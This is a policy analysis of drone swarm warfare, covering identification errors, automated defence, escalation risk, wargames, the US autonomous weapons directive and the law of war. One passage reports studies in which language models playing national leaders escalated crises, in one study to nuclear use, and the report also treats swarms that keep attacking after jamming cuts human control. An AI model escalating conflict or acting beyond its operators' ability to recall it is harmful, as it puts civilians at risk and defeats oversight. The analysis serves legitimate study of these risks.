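The surprises were useful here because the researchers selected for success. Unpredictability is less welcome in an enemy's swarm, or in one's own when operators can't communicate with it. If each side has ten tactics, there are 100 pairings to test, even without accounting for weather or jamming, and an army can only guess at the enemy's tactics.

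### Friend or foe

A friendly aircraft can identify itself by answering a coded radio request. If jamming blocks the request or the answer, the lack of a reply doesn't show whether the aircraft is friendly or hostile. Drones can also recognise friendly drones by their reported positions, but this fails when the link between drones is down or satellite navigation is wrong.

Cameras may not help much in telling friend from enemy, because the two sides' drones can look alike. The opposing teams flew the same models of aircraft in both 2017 competitions, and opponents in a war might also buy similar commercial parts. A designer can program the drones to attack anything that doesn't identify itself, which puts friendly forces at risk whenever the identification signal fails, or to attack only what they positively recognise as hostile, which lets more of the enemy through.

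As a swarm wins, a growing share of the drones it targets are friendly. Suppose its software flags 90% of enemy drones as targets, but also 5% of friendly ones. With 100 friendly drones and 70 enemies in the air, it flags about 63 enemies and five friendly drones, so 7% of its targets are friendly. When 75 friendly drones and five enemies remain, it flags an average of 4.5 enemies and 3.75 friendly drones, so the share is about 45%. Once the last enemy is gone, every drone it flags is friendly. The winning swarm therefore needs a reliable way to detect that the fight is over, which is difficult if its members have lost contact with one another.

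No published test shows a swarm turning on itself in this way, but mistakes over a single drone do happen. Scoles (2026), in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*, reports that in early 2026 the US military used a laser in Texas to shoot down an object it considered threatening, which was a drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency. Scoles mentions neither jamming nor a swarm, so the case shows that people can make this mistake under much easier conditions.

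### Why defenders want to automate

Defenders have very little time. If 100 drones approach at 20 metres per second and a radar detects them 2 km away, they arrive in 100 seconds. An officer who needs 15 seconds to examine each target can check six of them.

Waiting for permission to fire is also a disadvantage in a fight between two swarms. Suppose the side with 100 drones must ask for permission, the side with 70 doesn't, and each drone that is firing destroys an enemy drone every two minutes on average. The 70 drones will destroy 30 in about 51 seconds. If permission takes that long to arrive, the larger side will lose its whole advantage in numbers before it fires. War on the Rocks similarly argues that victory in swarm combat may depend more on better coordination and faster reactions than on better aircraft.

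Cost is also a reason to make interceptors autonomous. A Patriot missile can cost more than $4 million, while the Indian company Flying Wedge expects its swarming interceptor to cost about $10,000, according to Voice&Data's *India-based defence firm tests AI interceptor for drone swarms*. The company says the interceptor can find, choose and attack drones without human intervention, even under jamming. Cheap interceptors are most useful in large numbers, which would require many pilots without autonomy.

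The software may not be ready. Lange says that in most demonstrations, interceptor drones bring down few or no targets because cheap sensors and recognition software are easily confused. This is one commentator's opinion, and Fortem reports five interceptions out of five. But Ukraine's continued reliance on human pilots gives his view some support, since few armies have a stronger reason to automate.

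The case for automation is stronger in defence than in attack, because the targets are usually uncrewed. An officer can also make one decision for the whole swarm, as in CURTAIN CALL, by releasing the interceptors into airspace that friendly aircraft have left. That keeps some human judgment without a separate review of every target, but it depends on the airspace being clear, which it was not for the Patriot crews in 2003, when friendly aircraft with people on board were flying there.

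### Ending the fight early

A defender may be able to avoid a long contest between algorithms by jamming the attacking swarm's network. European Security & Defence calls this network a significant vulnerability because the swarm's members must keep communicating. Jamming can break the swarm into separate drones, but they may still continue their attacks.

High-power microwaves disrupt or damage the electronics inside drones, so they work even on drones that need no radio link. The British Army tested such a weapon on a range in west Wales in 2025. According to official figures in Defence Equipment & Support's *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, the weapon immobilised more than 100 drones in total across all the trials and brought down two swarms in a single engagement. TWZ's *British High-Power Microwave Weapon Successfully Tested Against Drone Swarms* notes that the Ministry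 of Defence didn't disclose how many drones were in the two-swarm engagement.

The weapon has a range of up to 1 km and costs about 10 pence per shot, excluding the equipment and its crew. The government had invested more than £40 million in research and development. At the time of the trial, Britain wasn't buying the weapon for its forces.

An American test in June 2026 was easier to interpret. Operators fired a US Army prototype based on Epirus's Leonidas weapon at 12 drones, and all 12 fell, according to Scoles. In October the Pentagon named four directed-energy weapons (a category that includes lasers and microwaves) for use and testing at US bases (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*).

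If a microwave weapon brings down a whole swarm almost at once, the attackers have no time for feints and the two sides' software has no time to react to each other. But a drone at 20 metres per second crosses the last kilometre in 50 seconds, so the crew must be ready and the weapon already in the right place. Armed drones that fall may also explode on the ground.

Microwave weapons are hard to combine with a defensive swarm because they can damage unprotected electronics on either side. A defender could send interceptors to meet the attackers several kilometres away and use microwaves only against those that get through. The two swarms would still fight each other, beyond the microwave weapon's range.

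## Could a clash between swarms start or widen a war?

Two swarms could start fighting when neither government wants war, or draw new weapons and countries into a war already under way. There is no documented case of either. In wargames, players have mostly reacted mildly to losing drones but forcefully to soldiers' deaths, so the risk of escalation depends heavily on whether the swarms kill anyone.

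### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, warns of a "flash war", named after the "flash crash" that hit American stock markets in 2010. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how one might begin. Two adversaries in a severe crisis keep their swarms near each other. The software must react to signs of an attack within a split second because a swarm that waits may lose its chance to fire. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or react to a sudden move or a simple malfunction.

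Suppose this happens along a disputed border. One swarm attacks because of the glint, the other fires back, and a few drones hit a border post and kill six soldiers. Before either government has a reliable report, both are deciding how to respond to an attack that nobody ordered.

| Step | What it requires | What jamming does |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm or accident | A sensor error, a fault or a stray drone | Makes stray drones more likely |
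| Automatic reply | Software that may attack without asking | Prevents a reply if the drones have to ask first; otherwise stops anyone cancelling it |
| Counter-reply | Similar software on the other side | The same |
| Losses before leaders understand | A fight that outpaces reports | Delays reports and blocks recall orders |
| Decision to escalate | Leaders who think they must respond | Leaves them with less evidence |

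None of these steps requires jamming. Two swarms with perfect links could complete the first four if their software is allowed to fire without human approval and the officers react too slowly. Jamming makes the fourth step much more likely, because an officer who recognizes the mistake still can't stop the drones.

False alarms are plausible. Altmann and Sauer report that Cold War warning systems reacted to sunlight reflected off clouds and to training tapes loaded by accident. Horowitz (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that when a Soviet system showed an incoming American nuclear attack in 1983, the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. The people who caught such errors had time to check because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

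Small drones are slower than missiles but may start much closer to their targets. At 20 metres per second, a drone needs 100 seconds to fly 2 km and nearly 17 minutes to fly 20 km. The argument is therefore strong for swarms that patrol within sight of each other and weaker for swarms whose bases are far apart.

People who are out of contact can also make dangerous decisions. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo after American depth charges hit the vessel and he couldn't reach Moscow, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*.

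Software could start the fighting, but a long war would still need human orders. Once a swarm has used up its drones or batteries, someone has to launch more, which gives an officer a chance to stop unless the launchers are automatic too.

Even if a single false alarm is unlikely to lead to escalation, the risk could accumulate over many alarms. In an invented example, if each of the four steps after a false alarm had a one-in-five chance of following from the one before, one alarm in 625 would lead to escalation. With 100 false alarms a year along a tense border, the chance of at least one escalation that year would be about 15%. A few harmless incidents are therefore weak evidence of safety.

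### What stopped the flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and recovered it in less than an hour. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the market losses at roughly $1 trillion. High-speed trading programs reacting to one another played an essential part. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast, then stopped the slide.

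Interacting programs can also go wrong slowly. In 2011 the pricing algorithms of two Amazon sellers raised an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million over several weeks. Suppose one seller always charges 30% more than the other, and the other always charges 1% less than the first. Both rules look reasonable by themselves, but together they raise the price by about 29% each round, so a $100 book passes $23.7 million after 50 rounds.

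The analogy is good evidence that tested programs can produce a result nobody intended when they interact, but weaker evidence about how such a fight would end. A stock exchange can halt every trader at once. Scharre pointed out in an article republished by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safes. Altmann and Sauer add that international politics has no authority above the two sides that could enforce shared rules. If one army pauses its swarm, the other can keep shooting. The deaths at the border post would also be permanent, whereas share prices can recover in an hour.

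One side can still slow the exchange by itself. Suppose each swarm replies to an attack with twice as many drones as the enemy sent. A single stray drone draws a reply of two, which draws four, and the seventh reply takes 128. But if one side doubles while the other sends only a quarter as many as it faced, each full round is half the size of the last and the exchange dies out. In general, the exchange grows if the product of the two sides' multipliers is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

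A side that shows this restraint and sends fewer drones may lose more of its own. The restraint also has to be in the software before the swarm loses contact with its operators, and the enemy may treat it as weakness.

### What people did in wargames

RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame about these questions, set in a future where the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance a regionally dominant China and every side had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead researcher, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the fighting in the game killed people, and that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring.

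*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report, says that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve. Turning on automatic fire can work as a threat because it shows the enemy that no leader will hesitate. But the government needs a working link to the swarm to withdraw the threat. If jamming starts before it does so, the swarm may carry out a threat meant as a bargaining move.

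This was one exploratory game with imaginary weapons, so the designers presumably had to decide how the machines would behave. It shows one way escalation could happen, but not how likely that is. RAND recommended more games.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provides evidence on the other side by comparing the loss of a drone with the loss of a crewed aircraft. In the study, 28 people with military experience played American military planners in seven teams. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and three that it was a plane whose crew of four had died. The teams had 30 minutes to plan a response.

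None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three of the other teams did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," the members of one team agreed. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever the type of aircraft, random assignment would produce this exact split once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

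Real incidents fit the same pattern. Russia took no observable action after Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015. When Turkey downed a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

These results weaken the last step of the flash war argument when only machines are lost. They apply less to an armed swarm that kills people, because Lin-Greenberg studied the loss of one unarmed, remotely piloted drone. His players planned for a military commander and didn't face an opposing team. He also expects that repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones.

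If losses matter less, clashes may also become more common. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports Lin-Greenberg's view that drones lower the threshold for starting confrontations. Nobody knows the real figures, but if drones made clashes five times as common and each one a tenth as likely to escalate, the overall risk of escalation would halve. If each clash were instead half as likely to escalate, the overall risk would be two and a half times as high.

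A Hoover Institution war game in autumn 2025 simulated the more dangerous case, in which a machine kills people by mistake. A journalist who took part describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The players advised China's president during a standoff with American ships near Taiwan. They could switch on an AI system that coordinated the Chinese fleet's defences and had reached 95% accuracy in tests. The journalist's team switched it on but required a human order before it fired. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops, and the two countries came close to all-out war.

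The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how often one would happen. But every group of players kept requiring a human order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. That is some evidence against the second step in the chain, at least while communication links work. If jamming cut those links, the same rule would leave a swarm unable to shoot back, and its commanders might be less willing to keep it.

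CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used randomised crisis games from early 2023 to study how people respond to uncertainty about a rival power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This casts doubt on the idea that the mere existence of AI makes leaders reckless, but the games didn't test what happens when two sides' machines fire at each other.

Newer experiments have used language models as the players. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on 21 simulated nuclear crises in which the game could escalate a player's move by accident, which happened in 18 of them. Payne found that models could mistake such accidents for signs of the opponent's character or intentions, as people also do.

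League and Dawson (2026) got different results with their own AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* The models found ways out of a border crisis until one side was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its terms. Then they used nuclear weapons. The cause is uncertain because the study had only a few runs and the models made freeform moves instead of choosing from a menu. Language models playing leaders are also a poor stand-in for the software that flies a swarm. These games are mainly relevant to the decision to escalate, if governments ask such models for advice.

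### When does speed make a first strike tempting?

Horowitz's 2019 paper *When Speed Kills* examines two properties of autonomous weapons, greater speed and reduced human control, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz says that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner. Leaders who fear a sudden defeat may give local commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch them on the first warning.

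Speed can also help, because if software detects a missile launch a minute sooner, the leader has another minute to think. Horowitz also argues that armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, which gives them a reason not to automate the most dangerous decisions. In his view, much depends on whether a nuclear-armed country is confident that it could still retaliate after an attack, since a confident country has less need to take risks with automation. He suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to take such risks.

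Launch sites create a similar problem. Suppose two armies keep their drones in trucks near the border, and whoever strikes first can destroy most of the other's drones on the ground. A general rates the harm from a war after striking first as 40, from a war after being struck as 100, and from peace as zero. The expected harm from waiting is 100 times the probability that the enemy will strike, so the general does better by striking first once that probability exceeds 40%.

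The enemy's general can do the same calculation, so when one side grows more afraid of an attack, the other does too. Hiding and scattering the trucks helps both sides. If it reduces the loss from being struck from 100 to 50, the threshold rises to 80%.

Jamming adds another reason to act quickly. A general who expects to lose contact with a swarm may want to send it while it can still receive orders. An attacker might well jam the other side's links before striking, so the sudden loss of a link can look like the start of an attack.

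Altmann and Sauer think swarms make it more tempting to strike first because they are cheap, keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger and are hard to defend against. A swarm could also attack the antennas, sensors and air intakes that nuclear forces depend on. The attacker might have little confidence in such a strike, but the possibility of one would make both sides more nervous. Johnson similarly warns in *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare* (2020) of pressure on nuclear-armed powers to use their weapons before losing them.

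An attacker that finds a nuclear launcher still has to hit it. Horowitz notes that mobile launchers would move while the attacker passed on their positions and sent weapons. A drone flying at 72 km/h would take nearly 17 minutes to travel 20 km, in which time a launcher moving at 40 km/h could cover 11 km. A swarm already overhead could follow the launcher, but would have to stay there undetected. To disarm a country, an attacker would need to find and destroy nearly every launcher at about the same time.

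### Malfunction or attack?

A government whose drones have crossed a border by mistake will want to say so, but it would say the same if the crossing were deliberate. It could support its claim by turning the drones round. If it can't contact them, it can't do this and may not know why they crossed.

The other side has to interpret the crossing in light of what it already believes. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour plans to attack today. Suppose also that an attack is certain to begin with a crossing like this one, and that there is a 2% chance of an accidental crossing if no attack is planned. The probability that the crossing is an attack is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 85%. In calmer times, with a 0.1% chance of a planned attack, that probability would be only about 5%.

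Jamming can make it more believable that a crossing was an accident. If both sides know that jamming has raised the chance of an accidental crossing from 2% to 20%, the probability that a crossing is an attack falls from 85% to 36% in the tense case. The stray drones in the Baltic states are a mild example, because they came from Ukraine, a friendly country, and officials had good reason to blame Russian interference. Officials would be less willing to believe that an enemy's armed drones had strayed by accident, and a government that wanted to attack could use jamming as an excuse.

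Flight logs might establish what happened, but investigators may have to recover the wreckage first. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes crisis exercises about a fictional "robot insurgency", in which participants' priorities included being able to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly. That ability would also help leaders after a swarm clash, though probably not in the first ten minutes.

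### Hotlines, separation zones and recall

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A jammer at the front doesn't affect a cable between capitals, so a hotline can work even when both armies have lost contact with their drones. But a call takes time. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* estimates that an Indian BrahMos missile could reach Pakistani territory in two to five minutes. That is too little time for a hotline call, whereas 15 minutes would at least allow one.

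Keeping the swarms apart can provide that time. With 20 km between them, a slow drone that strays leaves its own government nearly 17 minutes to explain. The distance also allows for considerable navigation error, since a drone using only inertial sensors, with the accelerometer error from the earlier example, would take about 34 minutes to drift 20 km from its calculated position. But a separation zone does not stop a drone whose software has selected a target on the far side, and a narrow strait may not have room for such a zone.

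Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading powers to limit or rule out encounters between swarms and to exclude nuclear weapons as targets. They doubt that those powers would accept it, because they would have to give up too much military capability. A temporary zone during a crisis would require them to give up less.

Jamming defeats radio recall more directly than it does other measures. Two governments could agree over the hotline to stop jamming for one minute so that each could recall its drones. A minute is long enough to send a short order, but either side could also use it to send new targets. A recall signal shared by both sides would be riskier still, because either could use it to call off the other's attack at any time.

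If drones' permission to attack expires on a timer, they don't need a signal to stop. Their government could say over the hotline that they will stop attacking at 14:20, and the other side could see whether they do. The promise gives the other side a reason to wait a few minutes before responding, although it doesn't prove that the attack was an accident. This works only if the government knows when the permission began and the other side can survive until it expires.

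Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Both sides would still have this information when communications were jammed. For example, if an army had disclosed that its drones climb and fly home after losing contact, its neighbour would be less likely to mistake the manoeuvre for an attack. But the neighbour would also learn that it could send the drones home just by jamming them.

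## What do military policy and the law of war require when contact is lost?

The law of war and the 2023 American directive on autonomous weapons both impose general duties to limit an attack beforehand and to stop it if something goes wrong, but neither has a specific rule for what an armed swarm must do when it loses contact with its commander. Jamming makes the duty to stop an attack much harder to carry out.

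### What the American directive requires

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often claim that it does. The Defense Department's directive on these weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. Human judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not steering it, so people can exercise that judgment before launch.

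Using a jammed swarm therefore doesn't automatically breach the directive. This flexibility is sensible, since a gun that defends a ship against missiles needs different supervision from a drone searching for targets over a suburb. But it also makes a breach hard to prove. An officer who lets a swarm search a whole district for an hour can claim to have exercised judgment, and the directive's wording alone doesn't settle whether that judgment was enough.

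The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time period, an area and other relevant limits that match what the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Suppose an officer gives a swarm 20 minutes to attack, and a headwind delays it. The drones could request five more minutes over a working link, but jamming blocks the request, so the directive requires them to stop.

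However, this duty applies only when the swarm misses the limit, so losing the link doesn't trigger it by itself. If the limit is 20 minutes from launch and jamming starts after one minute, the swarm may continue for the remaining 19 minutes and still comply. The directive allows, but doesn't require, the commander to make a working link one of the "other relevant limits", so that losing it would end the attack.

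The duty to stop also fails if a drone drifts out of the permitted area without detecting that it has left. The Department of Defense requires tests under realistic conditions against an enemy who uses countermeasures. Testers could therefore measure how far drones drift under jamming and tell commanders how much to shrink the permitted area.

Designers must also minimise failures, including those that jamming causes. This means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and the directive expressly rejects minimising the risk by never attacking. It gives no number for an acceptable level, so an army can choose a riskier lost-link behaviour if it judges the mission important enough.

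Tests must also include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which in a swarm means behaviour that arises when the drones interact, such as three separated groups attacking the same radar. The directive does not prescribe a method for finding such behaviour.

It does require extra tests for each new "operating state", and a test team could treat the loss of a signal as one. If a drone's command link, inter-drone link and position estimate can each be good or bad, the drone has eight states and 56 changes between them. A team could test all of these for a single drone, but it could not test every combination for a swarm of 60.

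### The rule that disappeared

The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms such as drones. Designers had to ensure that if communications failed or got worse, the weapon would not select and attack anything that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The 2023 directive has no such sentence.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
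|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous drone loses contact | Must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant limits |
| If the limits can't be met | Stop or ask an operator | Stop or ask an operator |
| Supervised defence that needs no senior review | Defence of crewed bases and vehicles, but not against human targets | Also defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, against objects only |
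| Waiver in urgent cases | Couldn't remove the legal review | No such exception, but a separate duty to conduct legal reviews remains |

The old rule only set a condition for avoiding review by senior officials. The Pentagon could still have approved a drone that chose new targets after losing contact if those officials agreed.

The 2023 directive partly achieves the same result through its rules on senior review. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from that review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone programmed to hunt for new targets when jammed has such a mode, so it needs the review. The drafters may therefore have considered the old sentence redundant.

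But the two versions differ when nobody intended the drone to choose targets. In the earlier example of a tank formation that scatters, the designers may have intended the software only to find the approved tanks again. The 2012 rule would have required them to build in a safeguard against attacking other tanks after the link failed. Under the 2023 wording, they could argue that the weapon is still semi-autonomous because they never intended it to do anything else. Restoring the old sentence would close this gap with little downside, since it would still allow attacks on approved targets.

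The 2023 text also drops "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. This change matters less because the text defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. A modified weapon needs a new review if the enemy countermeasures it is expected to face are so different that the old approval no longer covers it. An army that approved a swarm for use against weak jamming might have to review it again before using it against a better-equipped enemy.

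Some defensive weapons are exempt from senior review. An operator-supervised swarm that protects a base against a mass drone attack is exempt if it attacks only objects, and so is one that protects other drones. The exemption depends on whether the weapon was designed so that an operator can intervene, so a swarm can qualify and then lose its supervisor to jamming in its first battle. The restriction to objects reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because objects such as helicopters can have people inside.

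In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, including its check that a swarm will stop or ask its operator if it can't stay within its limits on time and area. The requirement to stop or ask still applies under a waiver.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. After the 2023 directive took effect, Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of any waiver and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

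The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, asked ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and tools for processing surveillance, and their answers give some reason for doubt. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, as reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also separate from the directive. But if an army doesn't monitor its software after deployment, it is unlikely to find out how that software behaves under jamming.

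### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days from 5 June, to update the directive. Whether the Pentagon did so is unconfirmed, and any changes are unknown. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it doesn't have to tell the public. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version available for outside analysis.

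The memorandum gives some indication of what an update should contain. It requires military AI to be both "robust" and "controllable". A robust system keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended conditions. A system is controllable if people can monitor what it does and take corrective action. A swarm that continues its attack under jamming is robust but no longer controllable. Stopping the attack wouldn't restore contact, but it would reduce the harm the swarm can do. The memorandum doesn't specify which quality should take priority.

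It also orders yearly reviews, which put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the whole chain from finding a target to striking it. That definition would suit swarms, because if a scout drone identifies a target and passes it to a bomber, it makes little sense to ask whether either drone by itself selects and attacks.

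Other American documents point towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

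Congress might write stricter rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Read literally, this would ban attacks by a swarm that nobody can reach, but it could also be read as a design requirement that allows such attacks as long as the controls work when the link does. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence about lost contact. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Congress had not passed a final bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

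### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to build and supply autonomous and robotic weapons for the whole American military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Pentagon plans to name its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October.

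Its approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to work with the armed forces and industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win the "cost exchange". The quoted mission doesn't mention human control, the law of war or lost contact.

This may not mean much, since mission statements are short and the directive applies to every combatant command anyway. But the new command's success will presumably depend on how many drones it supplies and how cheaply, and someone else will have to insist on tests that slow deliveries. The Senate draft would give that job to the Pentagon's independent testing office. Liang reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

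Its legal status isn't settled either. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress afterwards, but that some of the planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Congress could attach conditions about human control to that legislation.

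### Other countries' policies

Britain's policy is fairly close to America's. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence stated that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean live supervision or limits set beforehand, so British policy could also allow a swarm to attack while out of contact. NATO's principles for military AI, agreed in 2021, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they don't specify how to do this when the system can't receive an order.

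In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. One feature of these weapons is that nobody can stop them once they have started, whereas people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Jamming could make a swarm impossible to stop in mid-flight, but the ban would cover the swarm only if it were also lethal, operated without any human involvement during its entire task, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would admit to wanting such a weapon, so the ban might affect almost no weapons.

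Russia says the existing law of war is enough and each country should decide how to control its own weapons. That leaves it free to use drones that nobody can recall, like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a new international protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine has also tested a drone in Crimea that chooses targets without a radio connection. Accepting a protocol is compatible with using such drones if the protocol would restrict them instead of banning them, but a strict protocol could deprive Ukraine of a weapon it wants for countering Russian jamming.

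### Civilians arrive after the link fails

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets these out in detail. Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain have joined it. The United States hasn't, but it accepts the same basic principles.

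Suppose a brigade finds four ammunition lorries parked beside a farm road. An officer studies recent pictures, sees no civilians nearby and launches 12 drones, which need 15 minutes to reach the lorries. After five minutes, jamming cuts the command link. Four minutes later, two buses full of evacuees stop beside the lorries. Somebody phones the officer five minutes before the drones are due to arrive, but the officer has no way to cancel the attack.

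The rule of **distinction** doesn't make the attack unlawful, because the lorries are still a military objective and the drones are aimed at them. The rule would make it unlawful if the software mistook the buses for lorries and the army knew beforehand that the software couldn't tell them apart, because the law forbids weapons and methods that can't be directed at a specific military objective.

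**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage the commander anticipates. Lawyers judge this by what the commander could reasonably know at the time, not by the eventual death toll. The attack was probably lawful when the officer launched it, but it is probably no longer lawful five minutes before impact, when two full buses are beside the lorries.

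**Precautions** include a duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be disproportionate. When Britain ratified the treaty, it said it understood this duty to apply only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel. On that reading, the officer doesn't break the rule if cancelling is impossible. But the officer may still have other options, such as phoning the bus drivers, sending another drone to relay the abort order or asking friendly air defences to shoot the drones down.

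The duty to take precautions also applies while the officer plans the attack. If the officer expects jamming, losing the ability to cancel is a foreseeable effect of launching. Suppose there is a 20% chance that evacuees will arrive during the flight, and that 15 of them would die in the attack. If the officer could cancel in nine cases out of ten, the expected number of deaths would be 0.3. If jamming were certain to prevent cancellation, the expected number would be 3. No court uses such a formula, but an officer who ignores likely jamming could underestimate the danger to civilians tenfold.

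The officer should therefore consider ways to reduce that danger before launching. A closer launch site would shorten the flight. The drones' authorisation to attack could also expire after a set time, or their software could call off the attack if it detects a bus. The law requires only feasible precautions, so a brigade doesn't break it merely by lacking such software. An army that could easily have bought the software and chose not to is harder to excuse.

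### Can limits set before launch be enough?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that people exercise judgment when they authorise an attack. War on the Rocks makes this argument and considers autonomous weapons increasingly important for a war in the Pacific, where American forces may not have reliable communications. Armies have long fired missiles that nobody could call back, and lawyers judge those attacks by the decision to fire. The American government has also argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and so endanger fewer civilians.

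This seems right for many attacks. If an officer sends a swarm against a warship far out at sea, with ten minutes to find the ship and no others nearby, the swarm has little chance to do anything unintended. Requiring a live link would add almost no protection for civilians, and would let the enemy save the ship by jamming the link.

Critics reply that deciding on an attack requires judgments that software can't make and that nobody can make in advance. A news report says the UN human rights office doubts whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. Proportionality is the clearest example because it requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, which are different kinds of things, and the value of both can change during the flight. Destroying four ammunition lorries may be vital on the morning of an enemy offensive but nearly pointless that afternoon,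 after a ceasefire.

Defenders could answer that a swarm doesn't have to make the comparison if it has a sufficiently cautious rule. Suppose the drones abort whenever they detect more than two people within 50 m of the target. The law never requires an army to attack, so aborting too often isn't a breach. But the rule would put the army at a military disadvantage, because the enemy could probably protect its lorries by parking them near a market, even though that is illegal. The rule also protects civilians only if the software detects them, and it may miss people inside a bus or a house.

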